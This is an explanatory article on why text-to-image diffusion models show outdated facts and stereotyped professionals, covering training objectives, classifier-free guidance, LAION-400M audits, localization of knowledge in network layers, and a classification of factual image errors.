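# Outdated Facts and Stereotyped Professionals in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models: Causes, Detection After Release, and Repair

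## What does an image generator add when the prompt leaves something out?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a short written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until an image is left. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly scraped from the web. Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model from 2022, brought the technique to a wide public, and much of the research on these models' errors uses it.

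No prompt describes a whole picture. "The President of the United States" names an office but no person or year, yet an image of the president has to show somebody's face. "A photo of a CEO" names only a job, but the photo will also show a person of some age, skin colour and gender, in some clothes and in some room. (A generated person has no gender except the one a viewer or classifier assigns, so researchers speak of perceived gender.) Both prompts are under-specified, meaning that they leave out something the image must show. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) calls what the model fills in by default an implicit assumption.

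Stable Diffusion 1.4 filled both gaps consistently. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov reported in *ReFACT* (2023) that it depicted the president as Donald Trump, at a time when Joe Biden held the office. Only 4% of the CEO images that Orgad and colleagues generated with it contained a woman. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the model's default president is now correct, although the model has not changed.

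### From caption to picture

Training begins with pairs of an image and its caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand that grid into pixels again. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks to a grid of 64 by 64. They then mix random noise into the latent, a little for some training examples and a lot for others, and train a second network to predict the noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction:

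$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. No term in this objective concerns truth, dates or fairness. A caption helps only by making the image's appearance easier to predict, so if most photographs with "CEO" in the caption show men, predicting a man lowers the error.

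To generate an image, the model first passes the prompt through the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to give similar vectors to an image and a text that belong together and dissimilar vectors to those that do not. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In "the President of the United States", the vector for "States" is therefore the first that can represent the whole office, and Arad and colleagues intervene at that word when they replace one president with another.

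The picture begins as a pattern of noise set by a random seed, a number that the user or the software picks. The network predicts the noise, the software removes part of it, and these two steps repeat, often dozens of times, before the autoencoder expands the result into pixels. The same prompt gives a different picture with each seed, so one picture of a male CEO doesn't show that the model defaults to men. Researchers have to generate many images per prompt and count how often a trait appears. Orgad and colleagues used 24 seeds for each prompt in their main tests.

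The prompt reaches the picture through the cross-attention layers, in which the image under construction takes up information from the prompt's vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of them. Each layer computes a query for every location in the latent, and a key and a value for every token of the text. It then combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

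The product $QK^\top$ scores how relevant each token is to each location. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of a key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns the scores at each location into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives a weighted average of the values. Where a face is forming, a large weight on the token "CEO" brings in the visual associations carried by that token's value, which may include a jaw line and a tie as well as an office. In this design the keys and values depend only on the text, so they stay the same at every step and for every seed, which is why Orgad and colleagues chose them as the place to change a default.

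Another technique, classifier-free guidance, makes images match the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. This also makes the images vary less from seed to seed. When a prompt is under-specified, guidance probably strengthens the default, because it exaggerates everything the model associates with "CEO", including details the user didn't ask for.

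Newer models still denoise step by step but differ in other ways. Many train by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction between noise and image instead of the noise itself. Qwen-Image, an openly available model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, no longer uses separate cross-attention layers to connect text and image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a single stream of attention that includes both text and image tokens, so the text's vectors can also change while the picture forms. Text encoders have grown too. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Black Forest Labs (2025), the German company behind the FLUX.2 generator, pairs its image network with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language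 model and credits it with supplying "real world knowledge". In such systems, the president's identity may come partly from what a language model learned from text, and no longer only from captions.

### Useful, outdated, incorrect or stereotyped

Most implicit assumptions do no harm, and a generator without them would be close to useless. Somebody who types "a field of roses" expects a blue sky without asking for it. Orgad and colleagues note that such assumptions are useful, then list three ways they can go wrong. An assumption can be outdated, as when a celebrity has changed hairstyle since the photographs in the training data, it can be incorrect, or it can reflect a social bias in the data, such as the stereotypical gender of a doctor. Inside the network, a blue sky, a former president and a male CEO are all associations between words and looks, so we can only tell which are faults by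 comparing them with the outside world.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) defines hallucination differently. It counts any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply as an "attribute hallucination", such as the man in a white coat for "a doctor" or the tall, tiered, white cake for "a wedding cake". This definition is too broad. A photograph of a doctor has to show some face, so every such photograph would contain a hallucination, whichever doctor it showed. The examples do illustrate a problem that is visible only across many images, though. The tiered white cake is a perfectly good wedding cake, but when the model produces it every time, one culture's custom stands in for every culture's.

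An image generator's assumptions can be no newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing is in its training data, and developers can state that date in advance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the generator Nano Banana 2, gives a cutoff of January 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* gives the same month for the sister model, along with a general release on 28 May 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 28 May 2027. By then the model's newest training data will be 28 months old. Its assumptions can also be older than the cutoff. The US presidency passed from Biden to Trump in January 2025, so data that end in that month can include four years of photographs of President Biden but less than two weeks' worth from Trump's second term.

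A user who dislikes a default can often change it by writing a longer prompt. The Stable Diffusion model that made roses red by default, for example, made them blue on request. This works less reliably with stereotypes. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took stereotypes from two existing collections of sentence pairs and had a language model write three prompts for each scene: a neutral one ("A person sprinting on a track field"), one that added the stereotypical attribute (a Black person) and one that added its opposite (a White person). From 4,705 candidate scenes, they kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned toward the stereotype. In those scenes, 52% of the neutral images showed the stereotype and 5% the opposite, as classified by a vision-language model. The 52% is inflated because the scenes were selected for leaning toward the stereotype. Before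 selection, about a third of the scenes did.

Comparing the two explicit requests, one for the stereotype and one for its opposite, is more informative. Dai and colleagues looked at the scenes with the strongest default, where all three images from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype. In these scenes, Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 97% of images when asked for it, but produced the opposite in only 54% when asked for that. Another 31% of the images for the opposite request still showed the stereotype. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image they sampled showed a man. The pattern also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes. The gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero to 58.6 percentage points as that model's own default got stronger. An implicit assumption can therefore fill in what a prompt leaves out,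 and sometimes also override a word that is in the prompt.

### The model and the product around it

A model in the strict sense is a set of weights, numbers learned in training that stay fixed until somebody retrains or edits them. Most people use a product in which a company has added other software around the model, and each layer can change what an under-specified prompt produces.

Prompt rewriting is one such layer, in which a language model expands the user's words before the image model receives them. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) measures its effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using a separate vision-language model to check how many of a prompt's requirements each image meets. On five benchmarks in which the image model has to infer something unstated, a rewriter raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8%. On eight benchmarks whose prompts needed only more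 detail, the share rose from 69.3% to 72.1%. Rewriting helps most where the prompt implies something without stating it, though about half of the requirements there still go unmet. It also means that the language model can choose details the image model would otherwise fill in. If the rewriter turns "a photo of a CEO" into a paragraph about a grey-haired man at a window, it has specified the CEO's gender before the image model begins.

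Filters add another layer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks for breaches of the company's usage policy. They are run on the request, on any image the user uploads and on the finished picture, and each can stop the process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports safety results in nine categories, including sexual content, hate, self-harm and political imagery. None of the nine covers how often a job title produces a picture of a man. A picture that shows a former president as the current one, or a series of CEO pictures that are all of men, can therefore pass every check.

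Web search matters most for outdated facts, because it can find information from after the model's cutoff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, search in ChatGPT Images 2.0 was part of a "thinking" mode that OpenAI restricted to paying subscribers. The model's own knowledge ended in December 2025. Two people who asked in mid-2026 for a picture of someone who had taken office that spring could therefore have received different faces, one based on a search and the other on what the model had learned before the cutoff.

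Commercial systems are hard to test because an outsider sees the combined effect of weights, rewriting, filters and search, and usually cannot tell which of them produced the result. Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts on GPT Image 2 (the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0), Nano Banana 2 and the two open models, and all four averaged above 3 on a scale where 5 is the most stereotypical. When asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding, with no mention of race, each model produced a white couple. But Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the neutral requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession, so its average covers only the rest.

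Outsiders often cannot tell whether a product contains a diffusion model. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 have published their designs, and all three denoise an image step by step. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* gives latent diffusion as the architecture. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* places the commercial service Midjourney in the same class as OpenAI's older DALL·E models. OpenAI described those models as diffusion models and scheduled them for retirement in May 2026. Their successor, the image generator in GPT-4o, works differently. In March 2025 OpenAI called it "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it.

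Since then OpenAI has been less forthcoming about architecture. It declined to tell The Next Web whether Images 2.0 used diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mixture, and its system card for Images 2.5 covers training data and safeguards but not architecture. Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana 2 describes a "natively multimodal" model based on Gemini 3 Flash and does not mention diffusion. Researchers can count presidents and CEOs in these products' output as they would for any other generator, but the account of denoising and cross-attention may not apply. This gap in knowledge concerns many images, since OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the announcement of its November release, that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools.

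## How do web captions turn into facts and stereotypes inside the model?

Captions on the web rarely mention what readers can see for themselves. A law firm's page may put "our new partner, a tax lawyer" under a portrait without adding that the lawyer is a man. During training the network meets the word "lawyer" beside thousands of such portraits, and it learns how often each kind of person appears in them. For a prompt $c$ and an attribute $a$ that the prompt leaves open, the result is roughly a mixture:

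$$p(\text{image}\mid c)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\,p(\text{image}\mid a,c)$$

Here $p(a\mid c)$ is the share of pictures with caption $c$ that show attribute $a$, such as a man, and $p(\text{image}\mid a,c)$ describes how pictures with that caption and attribute look. The equation is true of any collection of pictures. In a diffusion model, $p(a\mid c)$ comes from the captioned training images.

The squared-error objective explains why the shares carry over. When a training picture is almost entirely noise, it doesn't show whether a man or a woman lies underneath. The network minimises its average error by predicting a blend of the possibilities, weighted by how common each one is. During generation, small differences in the starting noise push the blend towards one possibility, and later steps fill in the detail. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small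 model trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The final colour was recognisable while the image was still very noisy, and adding extra noise late in generation did not change the skew.

### A lawyer, an office and a newcomer

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures with "lawyer" in the caption, of which 700 show men and 300 show women. (The counts in this example and the next two are invented.) A model that learned this mixture exactly would draw a man for about 70 of every 100 seeds and a woman for the rest. Adding "woman" to the prompt selects the part of the mixture learned from the 300 pictures of women. Those are enough examples for the model to learn from, although a strong default can override the added word.

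Suppose 1,000 training pictures have captions that contain the title of an office but no name. The previous holder, who served for four years, appears in 950 of them, and the new one, who took over shortly before the cutoff, appears in 50. Given only the title, the model will show the predecessor about 95% of the time. Training gives a photograph from four years ago as much weight as one from last week, so the older pictures still count just as much once they are out of date. The default changes only when developers retrain on data with as many photographs of the successor as of the predecessor, which can take years if the predecessor served for a long time. Until then, a user can type the successor's name, because the training data include some photographs of that person.

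If the new holder took office after the cutoff, the count for that person is zero, and the title alone will not produce the right face with any seed. Whether typing the name helps depends on the person's earlier career. The training data may already include photographs of a former film star or finance minister under other captions, and the model may combine that face with the new office. For somebody who was unknown before the cutoff, $p(\text{image}\mid a,c)$ is missing as well, and the model can only generate a generic face for the name.

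A real network generalises across related words rather than keeping a tally for each caption, so pictures captioned "attorney" or "judge" also influence "lawyer". Users' prompts are also shorter and plainer than the captions the network learned from. This mismatch matters in the dispute over whether models exaggerate patterns in their training data, which is the subject of Seshadri, Singh and Elazar's *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023).

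### How guidance sharpens a skew

Classifier-free guidance, which plays the prompt off against an empty one, changes these shares. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the idealised version. With a guidance scale $w$, the model samples images with a probability proportional to

$$p(\text{image})\;p(c\mid\text{image})^{w}$$

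At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ the model produces its ordinary mixture, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence. Suppose, to keep things simple, that perceived gender is the only thing about an image that affects $p(c\mid\text{image})$. Write $O_0$ for the odds of a man to a woman with an empty prompt, and $O_1$ for the odds with the prompt at $w=1$. Bayes' rule then gives

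$$O_w = O_0\left(\frac{O_1}{O_0}\right)^{w}$$

If the empty prompt produces men and women equally often, $O_0$ is 1 and the lawyer's odds of 7:3 become $(7/3)^w$. The share of men rises from 70% to about 84% at $w=2$ and to over 99% at $w=7.5$, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

When the empty prompt itself yields more women than men, guidance can push a job towards men even if most of the job's training pictures show women. For example, if the empty prompt yields 60% women and the job's training pictures show 55%, the push is towards men because the job's share of women is the lower of the two.

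| Guidance scale $w$ | Men, if the job's pictures show 70% men and the empty prompt is even | Men, if the job's pictures show 45% men and the empty prompt yields 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 60% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 76% |

Real samplers do not follow the formula exactly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, studied a case simple enough to solve by hand, in which the "images" are single numbers on a bell curve. At a guidance scale of 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, while the two standard samplers they studied give about 0.39 and 0.25. Both samplers narrow the distribution more than the formula does because they apply the exaggeration separately at every noise level, and the combined steps do not produce the formula's distribution. The table above is therefore a guide to the direction of the change but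 not its size.

Experiments on image models support the direction the formula predicts. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales on each of three models. On a version of FLUX.2, as the scale rose from 1 to 5, the gap between a job's highest and lowest share of women averaged 15.9 percentage points. Most of the change came at low scales, as expected if the shares soon approach 0 or 100%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed further from the extremes. Averaged over the jobs, its largest departure from an even split was 32.5 points, or roughly 82 to 18, even though the scales tested went up to 12.5. The formula predicts splits closer to 100 to 0, unless many of the jobs started close to the model's overall average.

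Kim and colleagues also tested the role of the empty prompt. They compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, using four prompt wordings for each. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of images showing the workforce's majority gender in 96% of the cases where that majority is male, but in only 40% of the cases where it is female. Guidance switched from removing women to adding them at 63% women on FLUX.2 and at 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. The guidance formula gives this pattern if the empty prompt leans towards women. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt's vector towards "male" and changed nothing else, the turning points moved to 50% and 52%. This intervention on the suspected cause is better evidence than a correlation would be.

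Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at different guidance scales. The lawyer looked masculine and the librarian feminine at every scale, while the "lead scientist" stayed close to parity. The scientist result is the weakest of the three because CLIP scored how masculine each image looked, and the scientist prompt asked for goggles. A score near one half could therefore mean an even mix of masculine- and feminine-looking people, or a face that CLIP could not judge.

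Nobody knows the exact skew of the relevant training pictures for text-to-image models, so Roos and colleagues built small datasets with a skew they chose. The generated images were less skewed than the data with low guidance and few denoising steps, and more skewed with high guidance. The researchers also found an exception that the two-group formula doesn't capture. In a set of ten digits, each with its own typical background colour, strong guidance removed the grey background that most of the nines had. This happened because grey is the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes images away from the average. Guidance can therefore remove a trait that is typical of its caption if the trait is also typical of everything else.

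The number of denoising steps also changes the skew. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced between 94.9% and 98.7% men depending only on the number of steps, so a reported percentage means little without the settings used to generate the images.

### What the captions and pictures of LAION-400M contain

If the mixture account is right, counting who appears beside which words should predict much of a model's default behaviour. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this count for an entire web-scale collection in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their copy of LAION-400M, from September 2022, had 376 million of the 400 million captioned images originally listed from a web crawl. A detection program found 277 million people in it. They discarded figures with fewer than 30 pixels on a side as too small to judge, and kept 200 million people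 in 108 million images.

To label perceived gender, they had three vision-language models sort a sample of 3 million figures into male, female, mixed or unclear. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 examples, nearly all of which all three models had labeled the same way, and ran it on the whole collection. For perceived race or ethnicity, they used seven categories. They searched the captions for countries and terms linked to each category, then kept only the pictures on which the three models agreed. On held-out examples, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%.

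Those test examples were easy because the models had already agreed on them, so a comparison with human labels is more informative. Two annotators labelled 648 images. The gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". For race, agreement between the classifier and the annotators was 0.638 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person at labelling race, a task people do not do very reliably.

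About 42% of the figures looked male and 35% female, with the rest mixed or unclear. Roughly 28% looked White, four times as many as looked Black, the next largest group, and more than half had no clear race label. Girrbach and colleagues then examined captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than their share of the collection would suggest, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. A crime word in a caption can refer to a victim, a police officer or a film role, so these percentages do not measure how often captions call somebody a criminal, but a model that learns from co-occurrence still absorbs the association.

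Captions of men were also negative more often than captions of women (33% against 21%, excluding neutral captions), and the figure for people perceived as Middle Eastern was 40%. When the researchers grouped machine-written descriptions of the people into topics, weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. Some of the regional themes, such as sports and religions, are partly a product of the method, because the researchers used country names in captions to help select the pictures that trained the race classifier.

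Finally, Girrbach and colleagues compared the dataset with the models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They calculated the same share for pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word from each version. A linear fit using the dataset's shares explained 64% of the variation in version 1.1's output and 63% in version 1.4's. For CLIP, they measured whether each word's vector was closer to photographs of women or of men. The fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in that measure, depending on which photographs they used.

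This strongly supports the mixture account. The percentages describe how well the dataset predicts differences between words, so they do not mean that 64% of the skew for "lawyer" comes from the data. They also do not show whether the model exaggerates the skew in the data, because a steep line can fit as well as a shallow one. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so the counts from LAION-400M are a proxy for its real training data. The study is correlational, since nobody retrained a model on data with altered counts to see whether its output changed accordingly. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

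The researchers suggest that the unexplained third may come partly from indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender from other words that often accompany it. The straight-line fit is probably not to blame, since curved lines improved the fit by only one to three points.

### Filters and machine-written captions

Developers usually filter the images a crawl collects before training on them. According to *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), versions 1.2 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion used only images of at least 512 pixels on each side that were unlikely to be pornographic or watermarked and that a program scored 5 or higher for visual appeal. Such filters can change the share of men and women in the training data. If a filter kept half of the women among the 1,000 lawyers in the invented example but only a third of the men, 150 women and 233 men would remain, and the share of men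 would fall from 70% to 61%.

Audits show that filters treat groups differently. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program used to score visual appeal for the LAION collections disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Another common filter uses CLIP to discard images that match their captions poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that this filter removed some groups at higher rates than others, including some that were already under-represented, and so widened existing gaps. These findings concern whole collections, so they don't show how filtering affects a particular profession. For example, a filter that favours women overall might do so by keeping fashion portraits, without changing the balance among lawyers.

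Many developers now also replace web captions with machine-written ones. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* trained a captioning program, relabeled every training image with it and trained the image model on the new pairs. *i1* (2026), a recipe for an open text-to-image model, used a vision-language model to generate five captions for each image, which improved the results.

Such captions leave out different attributes. For example, the caption Girrbach and colleagues generated for one portrait in LAION-400M describes a woman with long black hair in a dark blazer, but doesn't give her name or job. A model trained on captions like this one would probably respond better to explicit requests for a woman, because the captions pair that word with the pictures. Which faces the model associated with a job or political office would depend on what the captioning program could recognise, and a program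 whose knowledge ended before an election would not recognise the winner as the office-holder.

There is little direct evidence on stereotypes. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) warns that generated captions inherit the captioning model's biases and can amplify them in a model trained on those captions. However, its checks on race and gender were preliminary and concerned training data for CLIP, not an image generator.

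### Where the associations sit

Counts can predict which associations a model will learn, but not where in the network they end up. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for them in Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a technique that earlier researchers had used on language models. It compares three runs of the same prompt, for example one that asks for a house in the style of Van Gogh:

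1. In the clean run, the model generates the image as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corruption but copy the activations (the intermediate numbers) of a single layer from the clean run.

If the style returns, that layer carried enough information to bring it back. The researchers repeated the third run for each layer and used CLIP to score how well each image matched the original prompt. They did this for objects, styles, colours and actions.

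The information was spread out across the denoising network's 70 layers, and its location varied with the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer, where parts of the image exchange information, brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, mattered for all four attributes. Basu and colleagues later edited that layer to replace an outdated president, and edits to the encoder's other self-attention layers did not work.

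The experiment shows that information passing through this layer is enough to restore the picture, but the model's facts may be stored elsewhere. Successfully editing a layer doesn't prove that it stores the facts either. Basu and colleagues found that most cross-attention layers had little causal importance, yet Orgad and colleagues had already changed the same model's defaults by editing those layers. Edits at several points between the word and the picture can evidently change the result.

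Newer generators have replaced this kind of denoising network with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar attention blocks. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They ranked the blocks by how strongly the words of interest, such as "the Batman", altered the image's vectors in each one. To test the ranking, they generated the image again, giving the top blocks a neutral prompt ("a character walking through a desert") and the other blocks the original. If Batman no longer appeared, the model needed his name in the top blocks to draw him.

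SANA concentrated its knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. The pattern also varied by subject. In FLUX, withholding the name from the top blocks removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of the artists' styles tested, but Van Gogh's took around twelve. The celebrity result is the most relevant to outdated facts because it suggests that a public figure's face depends on a limited number of blocks in FLUX. But because the test withholds text from a block, it shows where the name enters the image, not necessarily where the model keeps the face. It also doesn't show how much the text encoder had contributed before the first block.

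Stereotypes are harder to trace because both methods start from something the prompt names. An experimenter can corrupt or replace "Van Gogh" or "the Batman". In "a photo of a CEO", no word specifies that the CEO is a man, and corrupting "CEO" removes the job along with the gender. To trace the default gender, an experimenter would have to restore one layer at a time and record the perceived gender of the people shown, instead of how well the image matches the prompt.

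## Which facts do the images get wrong, and how do they go out of date?

*FAGER* (2026), a method for checking facts in generated images, gives two prompts that current models get wrong: "A molecule of Ethanol" and "iPhone 17 Pro". Chemists worked out ethanol's structure in the nineteenth century, so a wrong molecule was already wrong when the model came out. Apple released the phone in September 2025, so a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff has no training data on it. Retraining on newer pictures could fix the phone but would probably do little for the molecule, because the web has had plenty of ethanol diagrams for years.

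### Five causes of a wrong picture

Sorting the errors by cause makes it easier to tell which of them newer training data would fix.

| Cause | Example | Was the picture ever right? | Would newer data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role changed hands | A former president for "the US president" | Yes | Yes, once pictures of the new holder are common |
| A person's or object's look changed | The old bottle for a redesigned drink | Yes | Yes, once pictures of the new look are common |
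| The thing appeared after the cutoff | An older phone for "iPhone 17 Pro" | No | Yes |
| The model never learned the fact properly | The wrong bird for "snowbird" | No | Not by itself |
| The picture shows the wrong period or season | Headphones in the eighteenth century | Only for another date | Probably not, since most new pictures show the present |

Only the first two rows are stale facts in the strict sense, meaning associations that were true in the training data but are no longer true.

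A role can pass to someone new overnight, which can make both a model's images and earlier corrections to them out of date. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with an edit that makes "the US president" produce Joe Biden. The edit fixed an outdated default in 2024, but it would make a model wrong if it were still in use after January 2025.

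Changes in appearance attract less attention than elections. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a zero-sugar drink whose 2026 bottle has a black cap and an updated label. The old and new bottles share a name, so captions alone may not distinguish the two. For the third cause, things that are too new, Li and colleagues built 500 prompts from July 2026 news.

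A picture can also go out of date when scholars revise their understanding of a subject that hasn't itself changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) used DALL·E 3 to generate 400 images of a day in the life of a Neanderthal and compared them with 2,063 scholarly abstracts from 1923 to 2023. They used CLIP to measure how close each image was to the abstracts of each year, then averaged the 20 closest years. The images were closest to scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

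That date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 closest years were a quarter of all the years with abstracts, and even 20 years picked at random would average somewhere in the 1970s or early 1980s. The researchers' own inspection of the images is more convincing. Most showed stooped, very hairy figures with exaggerated brows, closer to drawings from the early twentieth century than to current research. The researchers suspect that generators learn from older material because it is easier to collect. In the journal database they used, most of the downloadable full articles dated from 1927 or earlier, partly because of copyright.

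### An earlier classification

Lim and Shim (2024), in *Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation through Factual Image Retrieval*, proposed three types of error, which they adapted from research on language models:

- **Co-occurrence bias** is the tendency to reproduce whatever pairing is most common in the data. When they asked DALL·E 3 for the Statue of Liberty in 1890, it drew the statue blue-green, although the copper was still brown at that time.
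- **Outdated knowledge** is a failure to reflect change over time. Their examples are "The chancellor of Germany in 2015" and the president of Portugal on a day in May 2019.
- **Factual fabrication** produces scenes that are unlikely or impossible, such as a snowbound Golden Gate Bridge for a prompt that mentioned only winter.

The examples of outdated knowledge are mislabeled. Both prompts ask about the past, and DALL·E 3 came out in 2023, less than two years after Angela Merkel finished 16 years as chancellor, so its training data almost certainly included photographs of her. The product may also have avoided real politicians' faces as a matter of policy. An outdated answer would be a picture of Merkel in response to a prompt for "the chancellor of Germany" today.

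The chancellor and the statue look like the same error, in which a date in the prompt fails to change the picture. The snow on the bridge probably has a related cause, since many photographs with "winter" in the caption contain snow. Classified by cause, all three are errors of period or season, and a newer model would not necessarily do better on any of them.

### Facts the model never learned properly

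An early example of wrong rather than outdated knowledge involves ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes, many of which have several names. Xiong and colleagues found 140 less common names that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew incorrectly and wrote 700 prompts to test whether an edit could correct them. One was "snowbird", another name for the junco, a small North American bird. The model could draw the bird when given its more popular name, so it had learned what a junco looks like but not that "snowbird" can mean the same thing.

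The 140 names are all failure cases, so they don't show how often failures occur. Some are also ambiguous. "Snowbird" is a common word for a northerner who spends the winter in the south, so a user who typed it might not have wanted a junco.

Image generators make mistakes even when a subject has a clear name and is well documented, as in architecture. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave 30 prompts to five commercial generators in January 2025 and collected four images for each. Two architectural historians marked every image as accurate or inaccurate. On average, 42% of the images were accurate. Accuracy ranged from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Google's Imagen 3, but the differences between generators were not statistically significant.

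The prompts included the three classical types of capital, the carved top of a column. The generators got Corinthian capitals right 95% of the time, but Doric and Ionic ones only 5% of the time. Doric is the plainest of the three, and the inaccurate versions often had the carved leaves and scrolls of a Corinthian capital. The historians saw the same tendency to add ornament throughout the collection. This tendency makes images of plain subjects inaccurate, and it may explain the 95% accuracy on Corinthian capitals as much as anything the generators learned about them.

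Rarity explains part of the pattern. Prompts that the researchers classed as common averaged 2.05 accurate images out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare ones. But a Doric capital is not obscure, which suggests that captions often fail to distinguish similar-looking things, a possibility Magrill and colleagues also raise. They also saw medieval styles confused with their nineteenth-century revivals, which is a wrong-period error.

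Newer generators still make many such errors. *Knowledge Visualization* (Zhao, Jin et al., 2026) tested 14 models from early 2026 on illustrations from school textbooks, checking each image against a short list of facts it should show. In history, the best model, FLUX.2-dev, satisfied 36% of the checks with English prompts and 40% with Chinese ones. These scores measure more than historical knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 33% in history with English prompts and 10% with Chinese ones, but in geography it scored 14% in English and 63% in Chinese. Its knowledge probably doesn't differ that much by language. The scores also depend on whether labels are legible, and the model that judged the images agreed with human experts only 80% of the time.

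In *KnowVis*, published in November 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate a model's knowledge of a fact from its ability to draw it. Their main test has 1,622 prompts, each about one piece of knowledge, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. An image passes only if every required detail is correct. Nano Banana 2 did best, while Midjourney V7 was among the weakest despite its attractive pictures.

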